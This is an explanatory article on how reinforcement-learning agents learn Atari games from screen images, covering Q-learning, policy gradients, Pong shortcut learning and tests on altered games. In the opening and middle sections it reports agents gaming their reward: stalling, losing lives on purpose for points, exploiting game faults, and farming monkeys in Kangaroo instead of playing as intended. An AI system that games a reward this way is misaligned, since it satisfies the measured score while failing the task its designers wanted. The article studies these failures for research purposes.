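# Game agents trained on screen images: how they learn when to act, and how they come to exploit or stall a game

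## How an agent learns to play from screen images and score

A game agent is a program that chooses the actions in a video game. Since 2013, researchers have trained many such agents by reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning. The program tries actions, receives a number that rates each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. In the best-known work, the agent receives only the screen images and the score. Nobody tells it the rules, what the objects are, or what each button does. Most of the games come from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, and run on modern computers in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The standard software for training and testing agents on these games is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013.

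Agents trained on screen images and score have learned to hit a ball with a paddle and to wait for a gap in traffic. The same learning procedure has also led agents to avoid serving in tennis, lose a life on purpose for points, and steer a boat in circles.

### The loop of frame, action and reward

The agent plays in a loop. It receives a frame (one picture of the screen) and picks an action such as "left", "fire" or "do nothing". The emulator applies the action, moves the game forward, and sends back the next frame and a reward, usually the change in score. An episode is one run of the game, from a reset to the end of the game or a time limit.

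The rule that turns what the agent sees into an action, or into a probability for each action, is its policy. Here the policy rests on a neural network, a large adjustable formula whose numbers (weights) training changes. Training aims at a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set it to 0.99 for every game in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), and much of the later work has used that value or one close to it.

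The action value, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. The starred version assumes the best possible play afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$$

where π stands for a policy and 𝔼 for an average over whatever chance the game contains. An agent that knew Q* exactly would need nothing else: it would look up the value of each button and press the best one. It has to estimate those values from play, though, and a reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of credit assignment.

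### What the network receives

The console produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues prepared these frames in several steps before feeding them to the network, and their method became the usual one.

The program first corrects for flicker in the screen images. The Atari 2600 can draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects in even frames and others in odd frames. A television viewer hardly notices, but a single frame may leave out an object such as a missile. To correct this, the program takes the larger of each pixel's values in the current and previous frames. It then reduces colour to brightness and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels.

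The program gives the network the four most recent screen images at once, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The differences between the images show the ball's direction and speed.

The last step is the frame skip, in which the agent looks and chooses on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent gets through about four times as much play for the same computing. Skipping frames can also hide objects from the agent. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper from the same group, did not use the two-frame maximum. With a skip of four, the lasers in Space Invaders disappeared because they blink at a matching rhythm, so the group used a skip of three for that game. In 2015, with the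 maximum in place, it used four for every game. The recipe has barely changed since. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same greyscale, 84 by 84 pixels, stack of four frames and frame skip.

At 60 frames a second, an agent that chooses an action every four frames makes 15 decisions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds. If the right moment for an action falls between two decisions, the agent must act slightly early or slightly late. It can still act more often than a person, since Mnih and colleagues put the fastest human rate of selecting the fire button at about ten times a second. The network's input is a stack of four pictures, each four frames apart, which covers about a fifth of a second. The network has no information about anything that happened earlier unless it left a trace on the screen.

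The same rate determines how much the discount factor reduces the value of a point for each second of delay. With γ = 0.99, a point one second away is worth 0.86 of its full value, a point ten seconds away 0.22, and a point a minute away about 0.0001. An agent with this setting therefore learns to pursue points in the next few seconds and gives almost no weight to points a few minutes away.

### Learning by estimating action values

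Most of the agents in this field learn by one of two families of method. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan set out in a 1992 paper, estimates action values and then acts on them. It relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action must equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

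After each step of play the learner compares the two sides and moves its estimate part of the way towards the right-hand side:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate for "left" is 0.5. The agent presses left, scores nothing, and reaches a screen where the best action has an estimated value of 0.9. The target is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, so the estimate for "left" on the earlier screen rises. Over many games, these updates raise the estimated value of the moment just before a hit, then the moment before that, so a paddle movement can receive credit for a point scored a second later.

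A table with one entry per screen would be too large to use. The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2013 and 2015 replaces the table with a neural network that takes the stacked images and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the target. Combining Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable, so Mnih and colleagues added two techniques to stabilize training.

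The program stores its last million frames of experience, about eighteen hours of play, in a replay memory and trains on steps drawn from it at random. Successive frames are too similar to be good training material, and an agent that learns only from its latest play also affects what it will learn from next. If the network currently prefers moving left, nearly all new experience comes from the left side of the screen, and training can settle into a poor solution. Drawing at random from a long memory reduces this feedback. A second device, added in 2015, is a copy of the network that supplies the training targets and stays frozen for a fixed number of updates, so that the targets don't change every time the learning network is adjusted.

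The DQN agent explores crudely, by pressing buttons at random. At the start of training, all its actions are random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10 per cent and stays there, and otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Random presses can easily produce a particular short sequence of actions, but very rarely a long one. An agent picking at random among four actions, one of which is to do nothing, would do nothing for a full second, or 15 decisions in a row, about once in a billion attempts. If waiting improves the score only after a long delay, an agent exploring this way is unlikely to discover it.

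### Learning by adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods skip the question of what each action is worth and work on the probabilities. The agent plays for a while, drawing each action by chance from the probabilities its network puts out. The program then works out the return that followed each action and compares it with a baseline b, roughly the return the agent normally gets from that position. Actions with a better-than-usual sequel become more probable in that situation, and the others less so:

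$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and the last factor gives the direction to change them to make action a<sub>t</sub> more likely. Each update is noisy, because a useless move shortly before a point gets credit along with the action that earned it. Over thousands of episodes, the useless move precedes good and bad outcomes about equally often, so its credit averages out. The most widely used method in this family is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one round of updates can shift the probabilities. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO as its standard agent.

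Because the policy is random, the agent explores without a separate mechanism, but it explores less as the policy comes to favour particular actions. Once the network gives "do nothing" a probability of 99.9 per cent in some situation, the agent hardly ever tries the alternatives there, so it gets almost no evidence that they might be better.

### Clipped rewards and lost lives

Two adjustments to the training signal contribute to some of the strangest behaviour. Some Atari games award one point at a time, while others award hundreds. To use the same learning settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. Hitting a target worth 10 points earns the same training reward as hitting one worth 200, so an agent may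 prefer frequent small rewards to an occasional large one.

Clipping remains common, but there are alternatives. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) leave the rewards unchanged and compress the estimated returns with a function close to a square root. A return of 100 becomes about 9 and a return of 10,000 becomes about 99, so the returns keep their order on a more manageable scale.

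The other adjustment concerns games with several lives. The emulator reports how many lives remain, and the DQN training program treated each lost life as the end of an episode. At the end of an episode, the learning target includes only the last reward and no future rewards, so the agent learns to avoid losing a life. Without this signal, losing a life reduces the expected reward much less. It causes a short interruption and makes the game end sooner, but that ending may be so far away that discounting reduces its effect to nearly nothing. Lintunen and Machado train without any information about lives, in line with a stricter test protocol from 2018. That protocol also includes sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one.

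### Timing strategies and degenerate play

In many games the agent knows well enough what to do, and the difficulty lies in when. Action values give an exact way to say this. Consider the difference

$$\Delta(s) = Q(s, \text{act now}) - Q(s, \text{wait})$$

where "wait" means doing nothing for one decision and playing as well as possible after that. A timing strategy is a policy whose success depends on the moment at which it takes an action, and its mark is that Δ changes sign from frame to frame. Imagine a single shot at a target that will be in line ten decisions from now and is worth one point. A shot now misses and is worth 0. Waiting preserves the chance and is worth 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 0.90, so Δ is −0.90. When the target comes into line, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, and Δ has jumped to +1. The picture on the screen may have changed by a few pixels.

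Mnih and colleagues published a trace of this kind from the paddle game Pong. While the ball was still approaching, the network estimated the value of every action at about 0.7, because any of them left time to recover. A moment later, the estimate for "up" was still high, but the estimate for "down" had dropped to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point.

The gap is smaller when a shot would hit equally well now or one decision later. Δ is then only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the network's estimates is enough to reverse the choice. A single reversal does no harm, but if the same error recurs at every decision, the agent never shoots. A network trained by policy gradients may not estimate action values. Its timing then appears as a probability of acting that stays low, rises sharply at the right moment and falls again.

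Degenerate play is behaviour that earns a high reward, or avoids losing, without playing the game as intended. It has three causes, though a single case can have more than one.

The score used as an agent's reward may omit part of what matters in the game. The game's makers chose what to count for people who already wanted to win the race or finish the level, but an agent starts without those goals.

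The game itself may contain a fault, such as a sequence of moves that yields unlimited points. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that an earlier method had found policies that exploited design flaws in several Atari games. That method evolved networks by trial and selection on exact repetitions of the same game.

Learning may stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. For example, an agent might learn to stand still because every clumsy attempt to move lost it points.

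When an agent behaves oddly, it helps to consider what a perfect learner would do with the same reward in the same game. If the perfect learner would behave the same way, the cause is the reward or the game, and better training will only make the behaviour more reliable. If it would play properly, the agent is stuck with a poor strategy, and more exploration might help it find a better one.

### From seven games to fifty-seven

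DeepMind's 2013 paper covered seven games. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It averaged 168 points in Breakout to the human's 31, but only 1,705 in Seaquest to the human's 28,010. DeepMind attributed such gaps to the long-term strategy that some games require.

The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, extended the test to 49 games, training a new network for each with the same settings. It used a human-normalised score, where random play is 0 per cent and the score of a professional games tester with about two hours of practice per game is 100 per cent. DQN scored above 75 per cent on 29 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where the ball clears many of them without further hits from the paddle. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player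 must make a long series of correct moves to earn the first points, it scored almost no points.

In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) overcame the last such games with the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. Agent57 adds an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, so it has a goal even when the score is not changing. It trains a family of 32 policies that differ in the weight they give to novelty and in their discount factor, which ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999. A separate selection program learns which policy works best in each game. The high discount factors were decisive in Skiing, which gives its reward only at the end of the run. At 0.9999, a reward one minute away keeps about 91 per cent of its value, compared with almost none at 0.99.

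A reward for novelty can also discourage an agent from scoring. In a small test world where an episode ended as soon as the agent picked up a coin, the policy that maximised score plus novelty avoided the coin and visited all the other squares. Badia and colleagues saw a related effect in the Atari game Surround, in which capturing the opponent earns a point but sends the agent back to a familiar starting position. Their earlier agent scored no better than random play in Surround, but using separate networks to learn the score and novelty rewards brought the score close to the maximum.

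Agent57 passed the human benchmark score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to pass it on Skiing. Badia and colleagues pointed out that the human scores may understate what people can do.

### Where such agents stand in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly addressed how much practice agents need, how the learning rule is designed, and what the agents have learned. The usual test of learning from limited practice is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, roughly the two hours of practice that the human tester had. Some agents built for this test learn a world model, a network that predicts the next frame, and then train largely on play generated by that model. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, found that objects in long generated sequences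 tend to duplicate, vanish or turn into other objects, which makes it harder to learn when to hit them. Their method lets the model copy pieces of the previous frame instead of generating the whole frame, and it outperformed the best earlier model of its type on Atari 100k.

People no longer have to design the learning rule. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a large population of agents played the 57 Atari games while an outer program adjusted the rule they all learned by. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), a version of this rule discovered on a wider set of games matches or surpasses hand-designed rules on Atari and two other collections.

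The hardest Atari games are still difficult for an agent that learns from one copy of the game with limited training. Lintunen and Machado tested such an agent, Wayfarer, on ten of these games, with 200 million frames for each. Wayfarer discovers multi-step skills, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder, and can choose one as if it were a single action. It beat comparable agents, but its median result was 69 per cent of the human score, and in Pitfall! no agent in the comparison scored above zero.

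Training has become much faster. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, and a PPO agent completes 100 million steps in these versions in under an hour on a single chip. But the researchers call the benchmark "far from being solved", because agents often get high scores by relying on shortcuts, which are cues that fail when the game changes slightly.

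General-purpose models that take in both pictures and text have not caught up with these specialists. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared several, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with PPO agents trained on one game each. The specialists ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible, even though the game paused while the general models worked out their moves. None of those three was its maker's newest model by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, so the gap may since have narrowed. The general models were particularly weak at judging motion. On questions such as which way an object was moving, they were right between 47 and 74 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, also stalled. In the second half of Breakout runs, it did nothing throughout 49 per cent of its turns when the prompt held its entire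 playing history, against under 1 per cent when the prompt held a short selection of that history.

When the game doesn't pause while the model decides what to do, the model's slowness adds to its difficulties. *AutoPILOT* (2026) names delay as a major reason why such models fail at real-time games, and *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) found poor real-time play across 100 small games built for the purpose. *Acting by Intent, Reacting by Sight* (2026) reports substantial gains from having a slow model plan while a lightweight detector monitors the screen for moments that need an immediate reaction.

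## Pong: learning when to move the paddle

Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen. On the Atari 2600, the agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the ball gets past its opponent, −1 when the ball gets past its own paddle, and 0 otherwise. The first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the result as points won minus points lost, so scores range from −21 to 21. Random play scores about −20.7.

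Pong is simple enough to trace how training assigns credit to a single winning hit. Researchers have also used it to find out which objects on the screen a successful agent depends on, and they often found that it depended on the opponent's paddle.

### Karpathy's agent

In 2016 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published a Pong agent that learns by policy gradients, in about 130 lines of code.

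The program crops each frame to the playing area, keeps every second pixel in each direction, and sets the background to 0 and the paddles and ball to 1. This leaves a picture of 80 by 80 pixels. The program then subtracts the previous picture from the current one to get a difference frame. A moving object shows up there as a patch of 1s where it has arrived and a patch of −1s where it has left, while anything that stood still disappears. A single difference frame therefore contains the ball's direction and speed, so the agent does not need a stack of four images.

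The 6,400 numbers of the difference frame go to 200 hidden units. Each unit adds up the pixels with its own set of weights and passes the total on if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. The network combines the 200 results into one number, z, and converts it to a probability of moving up:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

The program then moves the paddle up with probability p and down otherwise. The agent has no "do nothing" action, so it can hold a position only by alternating between up and down.

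The network has about 1.28 million weights, which start at random values. After every ten matches, the program changes them all at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t), \qquad \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t) = (y_t - p_t)\,\nabla_\theta z_t$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the difference frame, Â<sub>t</sub> is the credit for the decision at time t, and y<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the agent went up and 0 if it went down. If the network gave "up" a probability of 0.7 and the agent went up, the factor y − p is 0.3. Positive credit then raises z in similar positions, making "up" more likely there, and negative credit makes it less likely. If the agent had gone down, the factor would have been −0.7, a larger correction because "down" was less probable. The code also scales each weight's change according to the recent size of its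 gradients, a common way to keep the steps even.

Karpathy trained the agent on his laptop for three nights. It played about 8,000 matches, or roughly 200,000 points, and updated its network about 800 times. By the end it was slightly better than the built-in opponent. When he plotted the weights of 40 hidden units as pictures, several showed alternating light and dark spots along a path the ball might take. These units responded to a ball at certain points on that path, so at least part of the network tracked the ball. The input also contained the opponent's paddle whenever it moved.

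### How the winning hit gets its credit

The credit for a decision depends on who won the point and how long afterwards. If the point ended k decisions later, the credit is

$$R_t = \pm\, 0.99^{k}$$

with a plus sign for a point won and a minus sign for a point lost. Karpathy's code restarts this calculation at every point, so winning one rally gives no credit to moves made in the rally before.

Suppose the agent hits the ball at a steep angle and the ball passes the opponent 50 decisions later. The hit decided the point, and its credit is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. The agent keeps moving its paddle up and down while the ball crosses the screen. These moves don't affect the result, but they all get more credit than the hit. A move 25 decisions before the end gets 0.78, and the last move gets 1.

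If the agent learned from this one point, it would mostly learn to repeat the idle moves. Over many points their effects cancel. Let c<sub>up</sub> be the average credit that follows going up in a certain position, and c<sub>down</sub> the average credit that follows going down. The agent goes up with probability p, which contributes (1 − p)c<sub>up</sub> to the update, and down with probability 1 − p, which contributes −p c<sub>down</sub>. The average push on z is therefore

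$$p(1-p)\,(c_{\text{up}} - c_{\text{down}})$$

While the ball is flying towards the opponent, the agent is equally likely to win the point whether it goes up or down. The average credit is therefore the same for both moves, and the average push is zero, however large the credit is. The choice matters at the moment of the hit. For example, going up might meet the ball with the edge of the paddle and win 60 per cent of points, while going down wins 20 per cent. If the result always arrives 50 decisions later, the average credit is 0.61 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12 for "up" and 0.61 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.37 for "down". With p at 0.5, the average push is about 0.12 towards "up".

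In a single point, chance easily outweighs this push. The last idle move before a win shifts z by 0.5 in one direction or the other, four times the average push from the hit. But each of Karpathy's updates used about 250 points. If a similar idle position came up once in each point, the random shifts would average out to about 0.5/√250, or 0.03, while the average push from the hit would stay at 0.12. Over 800 updates, the push adds up in the same direction and the random shifts largely cancel.

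The same averaging applies when the agent makes a good return early in a rally but loses the point. That return gets negative credit, but returning the ball leads to more won points than missing it, so returns still get higher credit on average than misses.

Lost points are easier to learn from. When the agent misses the ball, the mistake gets nearly the full −1 because it comes only a few decisions before the penalty. At the start of training the agent loses almost every point, so nearly all the credits are negative. The program corrects for this by subtracting the match's average credit from every credit and then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the agent lost every point in a match after exactly 100 decisions. The first decision of each point has a credit of −0.37, the last has −1, and the average is −0.63. After the subtraction, the first decision has +0.26 and the last −0.37.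 Moves that keep the rally going now get positive credit and moves that end it get negative credit, even though the agent has not won a point.

### A shot the opponent cannot return

To win a point, the agent has to hit the ball at a steep angle, because the built-in opponent reliably returns flat shots. The angle depends on where the ball strikes the paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) worked out how rarely a beginner hits such a shot. The paddle is 16 pixels high, and only the outer three pixels at each end send the ball off steeply. The opponent still catches about 22 per cent of steep shots. The paddle can be at any of 156 heights, so an agent moving at random has about a 3 per cent chance (6/156 × 0.78) of hitting a winner. In their experiment, an agent playing at random needed about 2,230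 steps on average to win a point.

The paddle has to reach the right height at the right moment. If it settles in front of the ball early, it usually sends back a flat return, and if it moves too late, it misses. Karpathy's agent learned to wait and then move quickly to hit the ball with the edge of the paddle. The ball left fast and at a steep angle, and the agent often won several points in a row this way.

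In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained a stronger agent on 40 million frames. It beat the built-in opponent over 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. They first thought, from watching it play, that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

They checked this idea with saliency maps, which show which parts of the picture affect the agent's choice. The method blurs a small patch of the current frame and measures how much the network's output changes:

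$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

I is the series of frames, I′ is the same series with a blur around pixel (i, j) in the latest frame, and π<sub>u</sub> is the set of scores that the network turns into action probabilities. If blurring the ball changes these scores a lot, the ball matters to the decision at that moment. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the measurement across the whole frame and coloured the important areas.

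As the ball approached and the agent lined up its shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. Blurring the ball hardly changed the output. After the agent had hit the ball and neither paddle could affect the result any more, the highlight moved to the ball. The researchers' explanation was that the ball and the opponent follow fixed rules, so the agent does not need to check them in every frame. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this particular opponent.

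The maps support the first part of that explanation better than the second. The agent's network carried information forward from earlier frames, but the method blurred only the latest one. An agent that worked out the ball's path a few frames earlier and then focused on placing its paddle would produce the same map. It would rely on the ball and might play well against a different opponent. The maps also came from only three 2,000-frame recordings. To find out whether an agent depends on the opponent, researchers had to change how the opponent behaves.

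### Following the opponent's paddle

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reported an early sign of such dependence. The experiment used a copy of Pong and a network with 200 hidden units, like Karpathy's. In one version, the opponent followed the ball only when it was coming towards its side. In the other, it followed the ball all the time, as the Atari opponent does. Agents trained against the second opponent learned better policies and often won all 21 points, even though an opponent that is always in position should be harder to beat. The researchers suspected that these agents used the opponent's paddle as a second indicator of where the ball was. They judged such agents unsuitable for playing against people, who don't follow the ball as consistently.

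In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues found that a Pong agent chose its actions by comparing the height of its paddle with the height of its opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. They could see this directly because they had built the agent so that a person can read its decisions. It receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. It then chooses an action with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on those numbers.

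An agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle because the game keeps moving that paddle towards the ball's height, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The paddle may be the more dependable signal, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen and the paddle does not.

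Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary agents that learn from pixels had found the same shortcut. They took agents trained on normal Pong and made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Agents with high scores in the original game fell to the level of random play and could no longer reach the ball.

The ball was as visible as before, so the agents had not been relying on it alone. But a picture with a missing paddle is unlike anything in training, and a network can do badly on unfamiliar pictures for many reasons. A second test avoided this problem by leaving both paddles on the screen and changing only how the opponent moved. In this "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and starts moving again when the agent has hit it. An agent that depends on the opponent's paddle goes to the height where the opponent hit the ball, and misses when the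 ball arrives higher or lower. Agents trained on normal Pong also did badly in this version.

Saliency maps had not revealed the problem. For the agents that learned from pixels, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly. A saliency map shows that an object affects the decision, but not how. The opponent's paddle could matter because the agent is aiming away from it, or because the agent is using it to find the ball.

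Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, meaning that the agent pursues a side goal that happened to match the real one in training. In Pong, it is perhaps simpler to say that the agent learned the wrong cue. It still moves its paddle to return the ball and win the point, but it infers the ball's position from a cue that is usually but not always right.

### Testing agents on easier games

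The lazy enemy became part of HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The companies behind the games have not released the source code, so the researchers alter a game by changing values in the emulated console's memory while it runs. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that two memory cells in Pong hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting one has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next step, but overwriting the other moves the paddle. To make the opponent lazy, their program works out the ball's direction by comparing its position with its position one step earlier. While the ball is heading for the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball.

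Blüml, Tatai and colleagues later ran a much larger test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They simplified the Pong alteration by reading the ball's horizontal speed from memory. When the speed shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle still by resetting its vertical position to the previous value at every step.

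By then the collection had grown to more than 224 alterations of over 33 games. The study used 17 games, with one to four alterations each. There were 32 altered versions in total according to the main chart's caption and the list in the appendix, but 30 according to the running text. Some alterations change only colours. Others move objects by a few pixels, remove enemies or make moving things stand still.

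The researchers tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels. DQN and its later refinements C51, M-DQN and i-DQN learn action values. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Most of the agents were already available from other groups, but the researchers trained the PPO agents themselves. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. Each agent then played 30 episodes of every original and altered game, with sticky actions and no further training.

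For comparison, the researchers recruited people online and gave each of them one of 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. They were paid £7 plus a score-based bonus of up to £3. The paper reports 128 participants in its description of the experiment but 134 in its results. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study, and the researchers kept the data of 128 after excluding people who had stopped playing or reported technical trouble.

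To compare games with different scoring, the researchers measured how far each player was above random play, and how much of that margin was lost or gained:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

M is the player's score, and R is the score of random play on the same version. A result of −100 per cent means that the player has dropped to the level of random play. The table gives the Pong scores that Blüml and colleagues reported and the change calculated from them with this formula.

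| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents went from winning comfortably to losing heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, scored lower than most in the original game, but its score fell by only three points, so an agent can learn to win at Pong from pixels without depending much on this shortcut.

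The people in this study were beginners, and they lost badly to the built-in opponent in both versions. Their three-point improvement is uncertain, because the study had only about eight or nine players per game and the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. A DQN agent facing the lazy enemy still scored about as well as these beginners had in the original game. Unlike the people, though, the agents lost most of an ability they had shown minutes earlier.

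People's scores rose strongly in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars, and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The agents' performance fell in most of the games. Even IMPALA, which held up best of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Averaged over all the altered games, IMPALA still scored above the professional human benchmark.

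Some of the largest drops in score followed changes that a person would hardly think about. In Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the researchers coloured the paddle and ball red, while human players' scores rose from 8 to 10. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the side cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

Other drops in score have a different explanation. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her captured joey and can also score by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while the average for people rose from 460 to 2,431. The agents had learned to score by punching monkeys near the bottom of the screen, which was not the way the game's makers had in mind. Training had given them no reason to climb once the monkeys were gone. In Pong, the agent had learned the right task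 but used the wrong cue.

A few changes helped the agents. When the researchers replaced the hero of Asterix with his friend Obelix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much in that version, which suggests that points were easier to score.

### Does failing the altered game matter?

An agent that fails against a lazy enemy can still play normal Pong well. Training rewarded it for winning points against an opponent that always follows the ball, so the opponent's paddle shows the ball's height almost perfectly. An agent that uses this cue can win 20 points more than it loses. The reward gives even a perfect learner no reason to prefer watching the ball, as long as both cues lead to the same score.

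Agents might also score lower on the altered games simply because those games are harder. Earlier tests had often made games more difficult, so a lower score was weak evidence of what the agent had learned. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard, and used the human study to check. People did as well or better on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. The researchers argue that a player who understands a game should not score far worse when it is made easier.

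The 2024 *HackAtari* paper provides further evidence that the altered version of Pong is no harder. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on normal Pong, and the agents' score dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 when they faced the lazy enemy. New PPO agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start reached 18.1. The same learning method can master the altered game, so the drop comes from what the first agents learned in training.

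The comparison with people is uneven because the participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. People also played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice. A sample information screen in the appendix, for the version of Freeway with stopped cars, describes the change before play begins. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice or forewarning. These advantages can't explain the whole gap, because the agents had practised for 200 million frames and their scores still collapsed.

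So the altered games give little reason to think less of the agents' original scores. But they show that a high score in Pong is poor evidence that an agent can follow a ball, which matters to anyone who wants to use the agent outside the exact game it trained on.

### Removing the shortcut

The shortcut was fairly easy to prevent once researchers knew about it. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that their readable agent received. The agent then had to use the ball, so hiding the opponent on the screen could no longer affect it. It scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before the change. An agent can therefore win at Pong without knowing where the opponent is, because a steep enough shot usually wins wherever the opponent stands.

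They also gave the agent a small extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the height of the ball. This cut the average time to a winning shot at the start of training from about 2,230 steps to about 820. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent's paddle.

Both remedies require someone to notice the problem and know which object should matter. A more general approach changes the form of the input without singling out the opponent. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that received pictures with everything except the game's objects masked out. Two of these agents scored 18 and 19 in normal Pong and 12 against the lazy enemy, where the ordinary PPO agent scored −15. The opponent's paddle still appeared in every picture, but the agents depended on it much less. In Kangaroo without its dangers, however, they scored 0, like the ordinary agent.

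It is less clear why IMPALA resisted the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its correction for slightly outdated experience, its many parallel games, and its smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test these separately. They also suggest its network design. They describe IMPALA's network as more complex than the other agents' in their account of the experiment, but the appendix lists an IMPALA-style network for the PPO agents too. If the appendix is right, the network alone cannot be the reason, because PPO lost 33 points against the lazy enemy.

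## Freeway: learning when to cross and when to wait

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road. The chicken can move up, move down or stay still, and it earns one point each time it reaches the far side. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back and briefly stops it from moving. The game ends after two minutes and 16 seconds, so each collision leaves less time to score.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward as particularly sparse, because the chicken earns nothing until it has crossed every lane. An agent that plays at random moves the chicken down as often as up, and it scored 0 in Blüml and colleagues' measurements.

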